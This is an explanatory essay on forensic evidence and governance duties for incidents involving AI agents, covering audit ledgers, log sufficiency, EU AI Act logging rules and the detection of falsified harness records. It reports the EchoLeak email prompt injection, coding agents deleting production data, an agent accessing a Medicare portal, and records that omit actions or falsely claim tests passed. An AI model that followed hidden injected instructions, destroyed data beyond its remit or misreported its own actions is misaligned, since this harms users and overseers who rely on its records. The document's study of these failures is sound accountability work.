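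Turning off a model's randomness doesn't guarantee that investigators can reproduce its output. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model favour its most probable token, and fixed the random seed where the provider allowed it. They warn that the output of a model running on a provider's servers may still vary. The provider may also have changed the model since the incident.

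A rerun that doesn't reproduce the error therefore proves little. Suppose the checking agent accepts a forged letter like this one in 2% of runs. An investigator who did 20 reruns would have about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of never seeing the error. Yun and colleagues met this problem in an earlier experiment, which tested whether an unauthorised action depended on a suspect input. In the only case that qualified, the action didn't recur in two reruns with the input or in two without it, so they learned nothing about the input's effect.

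Sardianos and colleagues propose that the company save a "determinism capsule" during the original run. It holds every tool result, the random seed, the sampling settings and hashes that identify the model version. Investigators can then rerun the agent many times against the saved results, without sending real money, and see how often the harm occurs. If removing the checking agent's reply stops the payments to the thief, that reply was a cause. For a model that a provider may change without notice, Sardianos and colleagues would make no causal claim if they couldn't estimate the effect.

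Removing one agent at a time can also hide a cause. Imagine that two checking agents both confirm the false number and that one confirmation is enough. The payment goes ahead without either of them, so neither appears to matter. Sardianos and colleagues call the deliberate use of this trick attribution laundering, and they try to expose it by comparing the effect of removing all the agents with the effects of removing each one:

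ρ = (v(A) − Σ v({a})) / v(A).

Here v(S) is the drop in the probability of harm when investigators remove the agents in S, and A is the set of all agents. For the two checking agents alone, removing both prevents the payment and removing one changes nothing, so ρ = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, which clearly indicates shared responsibility. But the payables agent belongs in the set too. Removing it always prevents the payment, which adds 1 to the sum and lowers ρ to 0, so ρ no longer shows that the two redundant checkers share responsibility. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how ρ behaves in such mixed cases, so investigators shouldn't rely on it yet.

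This makes it harder to explain why the agent acted as it did, but it doesn't weaken the record of what the agent did. The payment order shows that €48,200 left at 09:03:40, whether or not a rerun reproduces the payment.

### Correct answers that the evidence doesn't support

A company with thousands of log entries may ask a language model to read them. Yun and colleagues used 64 cases from simulated bank transfers to test how closely models keep to the evidence when they do this. The agents in these cases had to cite the inputs behind each action with short labels such as "in-3". Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then had to identify which record the agent had cited.

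In 28 cases, identifying the right record required a table linking the labels to the records. When Yun and colleagues withheld the table, the correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. Sonnet still named a record in 26 of the 28 cases and was right in 22. Luna named one in 21 and was right in 12. A test that counted only right answers would have given Sonnet a good score, but a lawyer could discredit each of those findings by showing that the available evidence didn't support it.

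With the table, Sonnet gave a supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no mistakes in the 64 cases, with or without the table. These results suggest saving the table, which takes very little space, and using an ordinary program for pure look-ups. Yun and colleagues removed the tables on purpose, so the study doesn't show how often real logs lack them.

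### From the record to a cause

*AI Forensics* and the OpenClaw study explain how to recover evidence, but an investigator also needs a list of possible causes to test against it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from aviation and other fields that study accidents as chains of causes. They distinguish three classes:

- System factors come from the agent's development and fixed design: training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the harness.
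- Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as a vague task, an unsuitable tool or false information.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry the action out. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

The invoice loss has a plausible cause in each class. The harness let the payment through without checking for a phone call, the mailbox contained an altered letter, and the checking agent treated a genuine letterhead as proof of the account number. The classes are useful because each calls for a different repair. For example, if the checking agent were trained to examine letters more skeptically, the harness would still let payments through without checking for a phone call.

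Ezell and colleagues ask for every incident report to include some information that helps identify the incident's causes, and they want developers and deployers (the organisations that put an agent to use) to keep more such information for investigators.

| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Relevant extracts with sensitive details removed | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the harness, with times and identifiers |
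| System | Exact model and system version, public documentation, harmless settings such as the random seed | Training and design documents, a log of changes, secure access to the system itself |
| Tools | Name, version, abilities and access requirements of each tool | Attempted actions, returned data, errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before and after |

It is easy to overlook recording a tool's state before and after the agent uses it. In the invoice case, that record would show whether the agent changed the supplier file, and therefore whether next month's payment would also go to the thief.

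Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without any action by the user. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could identify the malicious email and the failure of Copilot's filters, but not whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied. To investigate that, they would need the activity logs and the model's reasoning text, and even that text may not reflect the model's actual reasoning.

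### Many methods and few cases

Sceptics can fairly object that this field has produced many more proposals than investigations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow "a first scaffold, not a validated standard". Sardianos and colleagues haven't built their system and don't know whether a busy company could afford it. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026), a method for preserving messages between agents so investigators can check them offline, draws on testbed observations. Gruber and Hilgert studied one version of one assistant on one operating system, and Yun and colleagues didn't test human investigators. None of these works shows that better-prepared companies reach sounder findings or do better in court.

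The objection is strongest against the new measures, such as evidence tiers and ρ. Hashing copies, recording custody and collecting volatile evidence first are much older practices that don't depend on any theory of AI agents. Some laboratory results are also useful without a court case. For example, anyone examining an OpenClaw installation can use the list of file locations now, although it will soon be out of date because the software changes so fast.

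Real incidents also provide some support. After its containment failure, AISI could look for earlier misbehaviour only because it had kept old transcripts. The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, is a much larger test of the idea.

A company can test its preparations without waiting for more cases. Brezinski and Killalea advised organisations to try out their procedures, because a plan that looks sensible on paper may not work in a crisis. The payables company could pick a payment from two weeks ago and give someone who wasn't involved a day to find out where the account number came from, which model version handled the payment and who had authorised the agents. This drill would reveal a log that is kept for only 24 hours, though it can't predict what a court would accept.

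## The case for making records a governance duty

People who treat records as a governance duty start from the gap between having a record and using it. Tracing a two-week-old payment as a drill, for example, takes a day of somebody's time, and having a logging system doesn't ensure that anyone does it. In the invoice case, a layered record would have contained the phone-call rule and an empty approval field before the payables agent sent €48,200 to the thief, and a seal would have kept both intact for the next eleven days. But if nobody at the company had the job of looking for empty approval fields, the supplier would still have been the first to notice the theft.

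According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), accountability requires identifiable actors, a way to question them and the possibility of consequences, and records support all three. A log can't supply any of these by itself. It can show that nobody approved the new account, but the company has to decide who answers for that, who may question them and what the consequences are. Nian and colleagues define accountability by what an auditor can determine, and supporters of governance duties would add that somebody has to appoint the auditor and act on the findings.

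### Decisions to make before the first run

The company's first decision is who owns the payables agent. The owner should be a person, such as the head of finance, rather than a department, because a person can explain in an interview why they let the agent accept new bank details. The owner also needs the power to stop the agent, because otherwise they could be blamed for a loss they couldn't prevent.

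The owner then approves a purpose, such as "pay invoices to accounts already in the supplier file". This would help an auditor distinguish between the two histories that fit the same log. If the head of finance later tells the agent to accept new accounts based only on the checking agent's confirmation, that instruction goes beyond the approved purpose and needs its own approval. An auditor who finds no such approval knows that the fault began with the instruction, before either agent ran.

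Rules change, so the record also has to identify the version in force when each decision was made. Suppose the company introduced the phone-call rule in March, exempted long-standing suppliers in May, and wrote a new rule in September. An auditor who has only the current rulebook might judge the June payments by the September rule. Attaching a version number to each decision prevents this mistake.

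An escalation path sets out who receives a warning, how soon they must respond and who takes over if they don't. Review means reading a selection of records on a fixed schedule, even when nobody has complained. Correction means changing the rule, the agent or the staff's instructions, then checking that the change works. After the theft, the company might block payments to new accounts until someone has phoned the supplier. Its record should show who approved the block and whether another forged letter, sent as a test, got through.

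### One ledger for events and approvals

Companies often make these decisions in places where no investigator would find them. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose AI assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to establish which version of the assistant was live, which settings it used and who approved them, but the answers are spread across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

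Their proposal puts technical events and human decisions into one chronological ledger, in three layers. The first consists of emitters, small pieces of code attached to tools that the company already uses. An emitter writes an entry when a training run ends, a new version goes live or a safety filter triggers. People add entries too, through a short form with three types:

- An approval authorises something, such as wider use of an agent.
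- A risk waiver permits a departure from a normal control, within stated limits.
- An attestation is a statement that somebody vouches for, such as that an evaluation is complete.

Each of these entries records who made the decision, why, what it applies to, any conditions and the supporting documents. The second layer is an append-only store that links the entries in a hash chain. The third is an interface auditors use to check the chain, filter entries, compare versions and export evidence.

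For the payables agent, part of such a ledger might look like this.

| Date | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Approval: the agent may pay accounts in the supplier file | Head of finance |
| 9 March | Deployment completed, with phone-call check switched on | Emitter |
| 18 May | Waiver: no phone call for suppliers of more than five years, until 31 July | Head of finance |
| 20 May | Configuration changed: check switched off for those suppliers | Emitter |

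The waiver makes an empty approval field much less ambiguous. An auditor could see that the company had decided not to phone this supplier, and could ask the head of finance about the reason on file. If the third entry were missing, the fourth would show that somebody had switched off the check without permission. A stricter version of the format for high-risk uses could also make the order compulsory by requiring an approval before any deployment.

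The ledger still can't replace a trace. Its common format has identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, but none for a single task or delegation. The ledger could show which version of the payables agent was live at 09:03, but an investigator would need the trace to follow the false account number. Ojewale and colleagues also claim too much when they write that replaying the hash chain confirms that nobody has truncated the ledger, since a hash chain alone doesn't reveal a missing last entry.

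The paper presents a working Python prototype, which shows that the parts fit together, but it reports no measurements of overhead and no trial with real auditors. It also notes that a ledger records the order of events but not their causes, so the bank in its example would still have to interview staff.

### Having a record and having enough evidence

A company with a ledger may assume that it is ready for an audit. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, calls this assumption the container fallacy: treating the presence of a trace, ledger or signed token as proof that it holds the necessary evidence. His alternative is to test sufficiency for one question at a time. He writes it as a relation,

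S ⊆ Q × P × 2^E.

Q is the set of questions an outsider is entitled to ask, P is the set of properties an answer may need, and E is the set of available kinds of evidence. 2^E is the set of all combinations of those kinds. A triple of a question, a property and a combination of evidence belongs to S if the evidence establishes the property well enough to answer the question.

The eight properties are who acted, on whose authority, what the action was, which policy applied, what the decision was based on, which data and resources the agent touched, which versions were in use, and how strongly the evidence is verified. A signed token that proves the payables agent's authority doesn't show which policy applied. To determine whether company policy allowed the payment to the thief, the company would also need the phone-call rule as it stood that morning.

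Solozobov's program merges the first two properties and scores each of the resulting seven. A property scores 1 if the evidence fully establishes it, normally 0.5 if the evidence partly establishes it, and 0 if it can't be recovered. The model's reasoning counts as opaque and scores 1, because the method replaces it with a description of what the agent could see and was allowed to do. Completeness is the average of the seven scores.

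He applied this to public accounts of three incidents in which coding agents caused or attempted serious damage:

- In July 2025 an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database.
- In August 2025 an anonymous user of the programming tool Cursor reported that its agent had issued a command to delete the user's home folder.
- In February 2026 Claude Code wiped the servers of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, along with two and a half years of student work. The operator later restored the data from backups.

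All three received the same score:

(2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 7 = 57.1%.

The public accounts established who acted and what happened, but not which policy applied or what limits the agent had. This gap matters to an outsider who wants to know whether anyone had authorised the deletion. The companies may still hold the missing evidence in internal records that they never published. Completeness would also fall to 43% if the opaque reasoning scored 0 instead of the full mark.

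The program then scored 140 synthetic scenarios. Ordinary rule-based software reached 100%, and the agent systems scored as follows.

| Kind of system | Inside one monitored platform | Across several platforms |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves the agent's actions | 94.3% | 79.3% |
| One agent with tools | 85.0% | 71.1% |
| Several agents | 67.5% | 53.6% |

The invoice run belongs in the bottom row. The ranking makes sense because approvals record a name, which can be lost in a handover. But Solozobov wrote the scenarios and scoring rules with these failures in mind, and he presents the exercise as a test of feasibility, not as validation, so the percentages shouldn't be used as estimates for real companies.

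His maturity scale is more useful to a company today. At level 1, staff assemble evidence by hand after a challenge, which takes days or weeks. At level 2, documented processes shorten this to hours or days. At level 3, the software captures the needed properties as it runs, so an answer takes minutes or hours. A company reaches level 4 when it tests the record against a set of questions, and level 5 when it monitors the results continuously and raises an alarm if they get worse.

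The overall level is the lowest among the properties that the questions depend on, because an average would hide a weak property. For example, if the payables company is at level 4 for amounts but level 1 for authority, it is at level 1 for any question about who allowed a payment.

### How easily a simple check goes wrong

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) measures the container fallacy using 64 synthetic cases in eight groups of eight. One group has complete evidence. In the other seven, something is missing, such as the policy or the delegation, or the evidence contradicts itself. Six automatic checks test whether the evidence in each case is sufficient. A check's overclaim rate is the share of all 64 cases that it wrongly accepts.

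| Check | Cases accepted | Wrongly accepted | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a trace? | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| Does a record match its required format? | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| Is there a ledger or signed entry? | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| Are four standard kinds of document all present? | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Does the record pass a specialised validator? | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Solozobov's property-by-property scorer | 8 | 0 | 0% |

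The first three checks accepted all eight cases that lacked a policy, the gap most like a missing phone-call rule, and all eight that lacked a delegation. A buyer who asks only whether an agent system has traces or a ledger could easily make the same mistake.

The last three rows give less support to Solozobov's own method. His scorer has an overclaim rate of zero, but so would a program that rejected everything. Unlike that program, his scorer doesn't wrongly reject the eight complete cases, but neither do the two simpler checks above it. The document checklist succeeded because only the complete cases contained all four kinds of document. A real company could easily have all four and still have no record of its phone-call rule.

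His scorer has the advantage of identifying which property is missing, but only 56.25% of its judgments on individual properties were correct. It was right 25% of the time when the evidence contained conflicting identities. Solozobov acknowledges these limits and that the cases are synthetic and don't measure how often real records fail. For now, the benchmark provides stronger evidence against simple checks than for his scorer.

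The payables company can use the idea without the software. It can add to its drill a short list of questions that a supplier or insurer might ask, such as "Who allowed this account number?" If the employee has to guess, the company knows which field to add to its records. Someone also has to be responsible for this test, because the answers will change whenever the company changes its agents.

### What the EU AI Act requires

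A company can drop its internal rules when it is busy, but a law can make them harder to drop. The EU AI Act's binding logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants or assessing a person's credit, and safety components of certain regulated products under Annex I, such as lifts.

The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. Providers develop a system, or have it developed, and put it on the market under their own name, while deployers use it in their work.

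| Provision | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider, through the system's design | Make the system able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months unless other law provides otherwise |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control on the same terms |
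| Article 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them |

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, logs must help people recognise risks and major changes to the system, monitor it after sale, and oversee its operation. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. A provider of another kind of system could therefore record times and errors, omit the chain of delegation and argue that it had complied. Article 12 also doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps.

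Article 26(6) requires a deployer to keep only the logs under its control. If an outside firm operates the checking agent and stores its log, the deployer of the payables agent has no duty under the article to keep that log. When several companies take part in a run, each could therefore meet its own duty without anyone holding the whole record.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require companies to keep logs but don't require them to read them. Other parts of Article 26 come closer to what supporters of governance duties want. Deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system's operation and immediately inform the provider if they identify a serious incident. Together with the retention rule, these duties suggest that the people assigned to oversight are expected to read the logs, although the Act doesn't say how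 often.

Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days at most. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can file an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must then investigate, but to protect the evidence a forensic investigator would need, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

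None of these four provisions would have helped in the invoice case. Paying a company's suppliers isn't on the Annex III list, so the payables agent almost certainly doesn't count as high-risk. Most office agents that handle a company's money or email probably don't either, even though they can cause large losses.

### The new dates

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the start date of the high-risk duties, which many guides still give as August 2026. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted the regulation on 8 July. The Official Journal of the European Union published it on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and it entered into force on 27 July.

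| Kind of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The guide *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* warns that the Omnibus did not delay the whole Act. It rolled back nothing already in force, and it added two prohibitions that take effect on 2 December 2026. Article 73 is in the Act's chapter on monitoring after sale, not the chapter with the logging duties, so a provider should check the article's starting date in the amended Article 113.

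Because of the delay, a company that starts using an agent to screen job applicants this autumn doesn't yet have to keep its logs for six months under Article 26(6). If an applicant complains next spring, the logs may be gone unless another law, a contract or the company's own policy required it to keep them.

### Guidance from Singapore and China

Guidance can cover agents that the law leaves out, but it is binding only if a contract or regulator adopts it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, provides the most detailed division of duties. Its companion report on agents lists auditability as one of ten principles and assigns the work to three groups.

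Agent developers build the logging system. It should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters and results, and reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved documents. Developers should also let users inspect what an agent did on their behalf. Deployers adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever operates the software that coordinates them (the orchestration layer) has to keep the logs coherent across agents and companies.

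This works well for the invoice if the company runs both agents on one platform. The developer would build the software so that it can record the handover, and the company would make sure the handover appears in a single trail. It works less well if the payables agent contacts an outside verification firm directly. Then there may be no single operator of an orchestration layer, and the two companies would have to set out the duty in a contract.

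The companion report also covers agents that keep running after the user who authorised them has ended the session. It recommends that organisations decide whether the agent's credentials expire, pass to someone else or need fresh authorisation. The payables company would need such a policy if its head of finance left, because the agent could otherwise keep accepting new accounts on a former employee's instruction.

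Bengio and colleagues say regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. This fairly describes the recommendations but goes further than current law, since the passage they quote from Article 12 requires only automatic recording.

Bengio and colleagues also quote two Chinese documents. The *AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0* from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, tells operators to "maintain operational logs for large model services, including system and user activities". CNCERT/CC, the national centre for responding to network emergencies, recommends a "complete operational log audit mechanism" for OpenClaw. Both documents are guidance, although Bengio and colleagues describe the first as "mandating" logs. The second is more relevant to agents because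 it is about software that acts on a user's own machine, where there may be no compliance department to keep a log.

### Auditing a developer and auditing a run

Two American state measures, Illinois SB 315 and California AB 1405, deal with independent audits of AI developers and their systems. The supplier needs a different kind of audit to explain a loss like the €48,200, one that examines a single run.

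Accounting also distinguishes audits from investigations. A firm that audits a company's annual accounts examines its controls and a sample of its transactions, and may never look at a payment that went to a thief. A fraud investigator follows that payment and may learn nothing about the rest of the company. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that the developer of the payables agent tests its software, follows its safety procedures and has a sound logging policy, but the supplier still wouldn't know who accepted the false account number. An investigation of the run might answer that question without showing whether the developer's other customers are exposed to the same fault.

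An audit of a developer could still improve the records of individual runs. The auditor could pick ten past runs at random and ask the developer to reconstruct each one within a day. A developer with a good policy but poor records would fail. An independent audit may not include such a test, however. Companies should also check the current text and effective date of each state measure, since a bill can change before it becomes law and a law binds nobody until it takes effect.

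### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received notice on 10 September, 84 days later. That is a long delay when trying to limit the effects of unauthorised access, because the government can't check its systems or warn anyone affected until it knows there may have been an intrusion.

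A duty to log would not have shortened the delay by itself, because even a perfect entry on 18 June would have had no effect until someone read it. A six-month retention rule would have preserved the entry throughout the 84 days. That would have helped investigators in September, but the notice would not have come any sooner.

A reporting deadline might have helped a great deal or not at all, depending on when the organisation running the agent learned of the access. The two public dates don't establish when that was. Suppose the organisation had to notify the affected government within 15 days of becoming aware, the normal limit in Article 73. If it knew on the first day, the notice would have arrived by 3 July, 69 days earlier. If it learned of the access only on 9 September, the deadline would have made no difference.

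A deadline that starts with awareness can also give an organisation a reason not to look. A duty to review the records removes this incentive. If someone had been required to check each week's outside connections for unauthorised access, and the 15-day deadline had started with that check, the notice would have been due by about 10 July. This assumes that the log included the connection and that the reviewer recognised it as a problem. Reviewers also need an escalation path, because a junior engineer may see the entry and not know whether contact with a foreign government is allowed.

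Of the duties considered here, I would put review first and notification second, because notification depends on review. The EU provisions require neither in a case like this. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems on the EU market to report to European authorities, but not to the owner of the system that an agent entered. A law written with agents in mind should also require notifying the owner, who is usually in the best position to limit the damage.

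### Paperwork that nobody reads

Critics of logging duties expect companies to keep the required records without paying attention to them. A company can satisfy a retention rule by storing six months of logs that nobody opens. A busy manager may tick the box on an approval form 200 times a year without much thought. A duty to record decisions could even make the record worse, because managers who fear that an approval will be used against them may give it by phone to avoid leaving a record.

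The research so far doesn't refute this. Ojewale and colleagues leave it to future studies to find out how auditors and regulators use audit trails in practice, and whether the prospect of an audit changes anyone's behaviour. The *DEMM-Bench* results give the critics some support. They show that a simple software check easily accepts a record that lacks the information needed to answer the question, and an inspector with a checklist could make the same mistake.

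The governance duty should be to read the records. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging every export of evidence, which creates a second record of who inspected what and when. If the head of finance was supposed to review payments every month and the last export was in February, an inspector can quickly see this. It would be much better for a regulator to check this than to ask whether the company has a logging policy.

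Reading records doesn't have to take long if the reviewer chooses the right ones. The payables company could review only the 200 or so changes of bank each year. If staff skip the phone call in one of every ten cases, a reviewer who picks 20 of the 200 at random has nearly a 90% chance of finding at least one missing call. At ten minutes each, the work takes less than half a day. The sample probably wouldn't include the one fraudulent payment, but it can reveal that staff are skipping calls before a thief takes advantage of it.

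The UK AI Security Institute's containment failure is some evidence that assigning people to read records makes a difference. Staff who had both the responsibility and the authority to act stopped the runs soon after the alert, though their quick response couldn't make up for the days that had passed before it.

A log of who opened which file can also become a formality, because reviewers can open a record without reading it. The company could test them by planting a harmless false entry, such as a changed account with no phone call, and checking whether anyone reports it. A reviewer who misses the entry may need more time, better training or a shorter list. If nobody changes anything after a second miss, the critics are right about that company.

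## Who must write the record

Even a careful reviewer can reach the wrong conclusion if the record is false. In most agent systems, the harness both runs the tool calls and writes the record of them, like an employee who makes a company's payments and is the only person keeping its books. The company running the agent can seal the record, preserve it and have someone review it, but how much this helps depends on whether anyone can trust a record that the audited system wrote about itself.

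People who rely on seals answer that timing protects the record. On the Monday of the invoice run, nobody at the company knew that a dispute was coming, so nobody had a reason to falsify the log. By the time someone did, eleven days later, an outside copy of the latest hash would have exposed any change. Ordinary observability platforms lack this protection because, according to *Agent Flight Recorder*, they assume a cooperative operator and don't commit the log to anyone outside.

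This argument works well when the threat is a manager who wants to alter past records. It is weaker when the threat is faulty software, which can fail without any motive, or an intruder who wants to hide a payment as it happens.

Designers of sealed records mostly accept this limit. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) claims only that anchoring a hash outside the company can prove that a record existed and hasn't changed since. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) concedes that a valid signature doesn't show that the company reported every session or that every event in the log is true. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asks each company to sign the record of its own agents' actions, which commits the company to that account but doesn't prove that the actions happened.

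A record can therefore be false even if nobody has changed it. Suppose the payables harness logs a phone call to the supplier at 09:03:35 that nobody made. If the harness seals the entry immediately, the seal will still verify eleven days or ten years later.

### False records with valid seals

In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record that aider, an open-source programming assistant, keeps of its own runs. They then modified aider to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a paragraph the model had never written, reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records.

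That result follows from how a hash chain works, so their inspection of existing software is more informative. They examined 16 agent frameworks, including Codex, OpenHands and Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Thirteen had nothing similar, and the other three had an append-only log, but their own software wrote it.

A language model did this inspection and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another vendor gave the same verdict in 15 of the 16 cases and partial credit in the other. People didn't recheck these verdicts, but two annotators rechecked other parts of the audit and agreed with the model on 26 of 33 judgments, just under the 80% standard Dai and colleagues had set. The finding that no framework qualifies is probably right, but it covers only software with public source code,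 which excludes Claude Code.

Records can also be wrong without anyone intending it. SWE-agent rejects some replies without logging them, which affected 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Of the 412 tool calls the model made in those 28 runs, 37 (9%) were missing from the record. Across all the harnesses, Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside account and found 33 that would mislead a reader. SWE-agent produced 31 of these, and the other harnesses only two. But someone who has only the record can't tell whether it is misleading.

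*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which records include actions that the agent never took. The error involves TAU-bench, which tests agents on customer service tasks such as changing airline bookings. The test software keeps a list of the agent's actions. To grade a run, it resets the data and replays the correct actions through the same function, which adds them to the same list. HAL, which archives the results, then stores the whole list as the agent's work.

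The grader's actions appear in 68% of the 2,334 public airline records. In 58 records, the agent made no tool calls, yet the record contains the complete correct sequence. Sealing one of these records would preserve the grader's actions as if they were the agent's.

### What a reader can tell from one account

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could spot false entries that a seal can't expose. They had five harnesses work on 14 programming tasks for up to seven minutes each. Eight tasks recreated failures from real systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of software faults. Each harness did each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, which gave 140 primary runs. They repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and did another 84 with GPT-5.5, using three of the harnesses.

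Three models then acted as examiners. Each received the record of a run and two files that the harness hadn't written: the output of the failing test before the run and the final change to the code. Each examiner had to report what the agent did, what the fault was and whether anyone had altered the record, quoting its evidence. A program located each quotation and identified who had written the passage.

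For the question about alterations, Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and removed, changed or added one entry in each copy. Human readers also did parts of the test. The percentages below are for the primary runs.

| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence that went beyond the agent's own words | Reader's own estimate of that share | Altered copies noticed | Clean copies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
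| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | 87% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 41% | 96% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48% | 94% | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 runs | – | – | 37% | 10% |

The records were clearly useful, since examiners who saw only the final code named the fault in at most 17% of runs. But all three models overrated their evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points. They often quoted the agent's own statements and labelled them as independently supported. Even the figures in the third column are based on a generous count, which includes tool output that the harness itself had filed.

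An auditor would care most about the last two columns. If somebody had altered 10 of 100 records, Sonnet would flag about five of those and about five clean ones, so roughly half of its flags would be correct. Gemini would flag eight or nine of the altered records, but also nearly 40 clean ones.

These rates apply to careful alterations. Dai and colleagues revised their method five times, until Sonnet, shown both copies side by side, could pick the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Readers would probably catch clumsy alterations more often.

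The wording of the question also mattered. When Dai and colleagues asked only what had happened in the falsified aider runs, Sonnet quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's own report all 14 times. When they asked whether the record was faithful, it flagged all 14. The direct question didn't help with omissions. Sonnet called seven of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also five of 13 honest ones. An invented test result can look suspicious because the record contains no matching test output, whereas a missing reply may leave no visible gap.

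### Why a log can't prove its own completeness

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, give a short proof that better analysis can't solve the problem of omissions. Suppose the payables company claims that somebody phoned the supplier before every payment to a changed account last month. Its signed log contains two such payments, each with a phone call. There are at least two possible histories:

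- The company made only those two payments, so the claim is true.
- The agent made a third payment without a phone call and left it out of the log, so the claim is false.

The log is identical in both cases, as it was with the two histories of delegated authority, so no method that reads only the log can tell the cases apart. The only sound verdict is that the evidence is insufficient. Anchoring the log with an outsider doesn't change this, because the anchor covers only the entries the company submitted.

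It takes less evidence to refute the claim than to support it. An auditor can refute it with a record of one payment and a complete, independent list of phone calls that doesn't include the supplier. To support it, the auditor needs an independent record that would have shown any further payment. Accountants make the same distinction when they test for occurrence (whether the recorded events happened) and completeness (whether the books include every event).

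Zhao and colleagues assume that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. The airline records show that real software can also log actions that never happened. If invented actions were possible, the company's own log would be even less reliable, so the conclusion about omissions still holds.

### A second writer at two boundaries

A second writer is a process outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same run. Dai and colleagues placed theirs at two points that a harness can't avoid, because it must exchange text with a model and act on a machine. A relay at the model boundary copies every request and reply, and another process at the environment boundary logs each program that starts and each file that changes. Both write to a ledger that the harness can't edit.

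A program then compares the ledger and the record in both directions. If an entry is in the ledger but not in the record, the harness omitted it. If an entry in the record has no match in the ledger, the harness invented or changed it. Dai and colleagues call the search for unmatched record entries the reverse check. For a dishonest harness in the invoice case, the comparison might look like this.

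| Ledger | Harness's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model asks to open the PDF | The same request | Match |
| Model writes that the letterhead is genuine | No entry | Omission |
| No entry | Model writes that it has phoned the supplier | Invention |
| Model asks to pay the new account | Model asks to pay the old account | Change |

The comparison doesn't need a language model. Each record format needs 15 to 26 lines of code to split the file into entries, plus a list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself. The rest of the code is about 230 lines. The relay added a median of about 1.2 milliseconds per model call.

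The strong results come from the mechanical comparison, and giving the ledger to a reader achieved much less. On the primary runs, it changed how often the examiners named the fault by no more than about two points. Dai and colleagues didn't ask the examiners to use the ledger to look for alterations, so it might still help a reader find them.

### How many false records the comparison found

Dai and colleagues made the tests progressively more like a real audit.

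| Test | False records reported | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Aider writing falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Primary runs, with the original available | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| DeepSeek runs, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 with all exemptions; 37 with those named beforehand |
| GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

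The third row has a problem with false alarms. The reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 clean records when it used only the exemptions that Dai and colleagues had named before reading any of the records. Most of these alarms had the same harmless cause. A run's last tool output never goes back to the model, so the copy of the model's traffic doesn't contain it. Dai and colleagues had exempted this case for one record format and later extended the exemption to two more.

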